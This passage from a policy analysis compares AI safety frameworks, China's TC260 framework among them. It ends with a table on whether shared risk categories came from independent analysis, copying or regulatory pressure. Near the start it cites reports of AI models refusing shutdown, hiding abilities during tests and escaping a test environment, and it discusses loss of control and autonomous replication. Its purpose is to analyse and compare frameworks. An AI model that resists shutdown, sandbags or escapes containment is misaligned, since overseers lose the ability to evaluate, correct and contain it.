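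TC260's chapters on principles and inherent risks name no Western framework, but they draw on industry reports about models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems outside it. The last example closely resembles the July 2026 incident involving an OpenAI model. Chinese officials may therefore have reached their own conclusions, but partly from evidence that Western companies and researchers produced.

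Other sources support this mixed account. *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework's first version, in 2024, already discussed frontier risks at some length, so Chinese officials did not wait for the European Code. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in official thinking largely to the technology's development, but also to groups within China that had raised these issues with the leadership.

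Shared terms can still mislead. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping mentioned losing control of AI, but according to DigiChina's *Forum*, it is unclear whether Chinese leaders mean the same thing as safety researchers abroad. Chinese state bodies have not always agreed on priorities. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a government white paper that raised the risk of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not mention other weapons or cyber misuse, and a state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

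Legal pressure in China is also softer. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the internet regulator has relied on yearly updates to this framework rather than rushing to issue new binding laws. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said version 3.0 was not mandatory but gave regulators a standard for measuring companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes going further by building requirements like those in Western safety frameworks into the country's emergency planning.

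Chinese researchers do not seem to have needed Western regulation to adopt much of the list, since a Shanghai research laboratory had little reason to write for Californian or EU regulators. This suggests that shared research and copying explain the overlap better than anticipation of regulation does. TC260's framework is some evidence of independent analysis, at least on cyberattacks and loss of control. But none of METR's twelve frameworks comes from a Chinese company, so the comparison is mostly between Western companies and Chinese research and standards bodies.

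### The evidence for each category

| Category | Independent analysis | Copying and shared advisers | Regulatory anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **For:** OpenAI and Anthropic tested models with experts in 2023. **Against:** companies consulted some of the same experts. | **For:** Microsoft repeats OpenAI's wording. **Against:** baselines and assumed attackers differ. | **For:** the White House named the danger before the first framework. **Against:** developers were already testing for it. |
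| Cyber offence | **For:** companies fear different attacks, and models later became skilled hackers. **Against:** GPT-4 had performed poorly. | **For:** Shanghai researchers repeat DeepMind's definition. **Against:** Western thresholds have little in common. | **For:** Anthropic has tiers only in its compliance framework. **Against:** OpenAI and DeepMind set thresholds before any law. |
| AI R&D automation | **For:** each early developer defines it differently. **Against:** staff from all three had put their names to a paper listing it in 2023. | **For:** Microsoft's top level closely resembles DeepMind's. **Against:** OpenAI and Anthropic use very different tests. | **For:** an American memorandum and the first European draft named it. **Against:** OpenAI and DeepMind acted earlier, and neither the Code nor SB 53 lists it separately. |
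| Loss of control | **For:** Chinese officials also identify the danger. **Against:** they rely partly on reports about other countries' models. | **For:** DeepMind's definition matches the Code's and METR's. **Against:** OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment. | **For:** Meta added it after the Code and SB 53. **Against:** Anthropic covered uncontrolled models in 2023. |
| Autonomous replication | **For:** OpenAI demoted it after examining the threat model. **Against:** companies first took up ARC's idea and tests. | **For:** ARC's phrase spread to companies and governments. **Against:** most companies later dropped it as a main category. | **For:** the White House named it in July 2023. **Against:** it declined even though the Code still mentions it. |
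| Persuasion | **For:** OpenAI and DeepMind reached opposite decisions, and DeepMind cites its own research. **Against:** OpenAI published no analysis of the likely damage. | **For:** the joint 2023 paper listed it. **Against:** DeepMind added it after OpenAI dropped it. | **For:** xAI cites the Code, and OpenAI covers it in a compliance document. **Against:** OpenAI dropped it while European drafts listed it. |
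| Discrimination, which most developers leave out | **For:** it fits poorly with definitions based on sudden catastrophe. **Against:** few developers explain the omission. | **For:** OpenAI, Meta and the Forum use similar conditions that tend to exclude it. **Against:** Cohere and NVIDIA include it. | **For:** the final Code made it optional. **Against:** companies had left it out when governments were still asking for it. |
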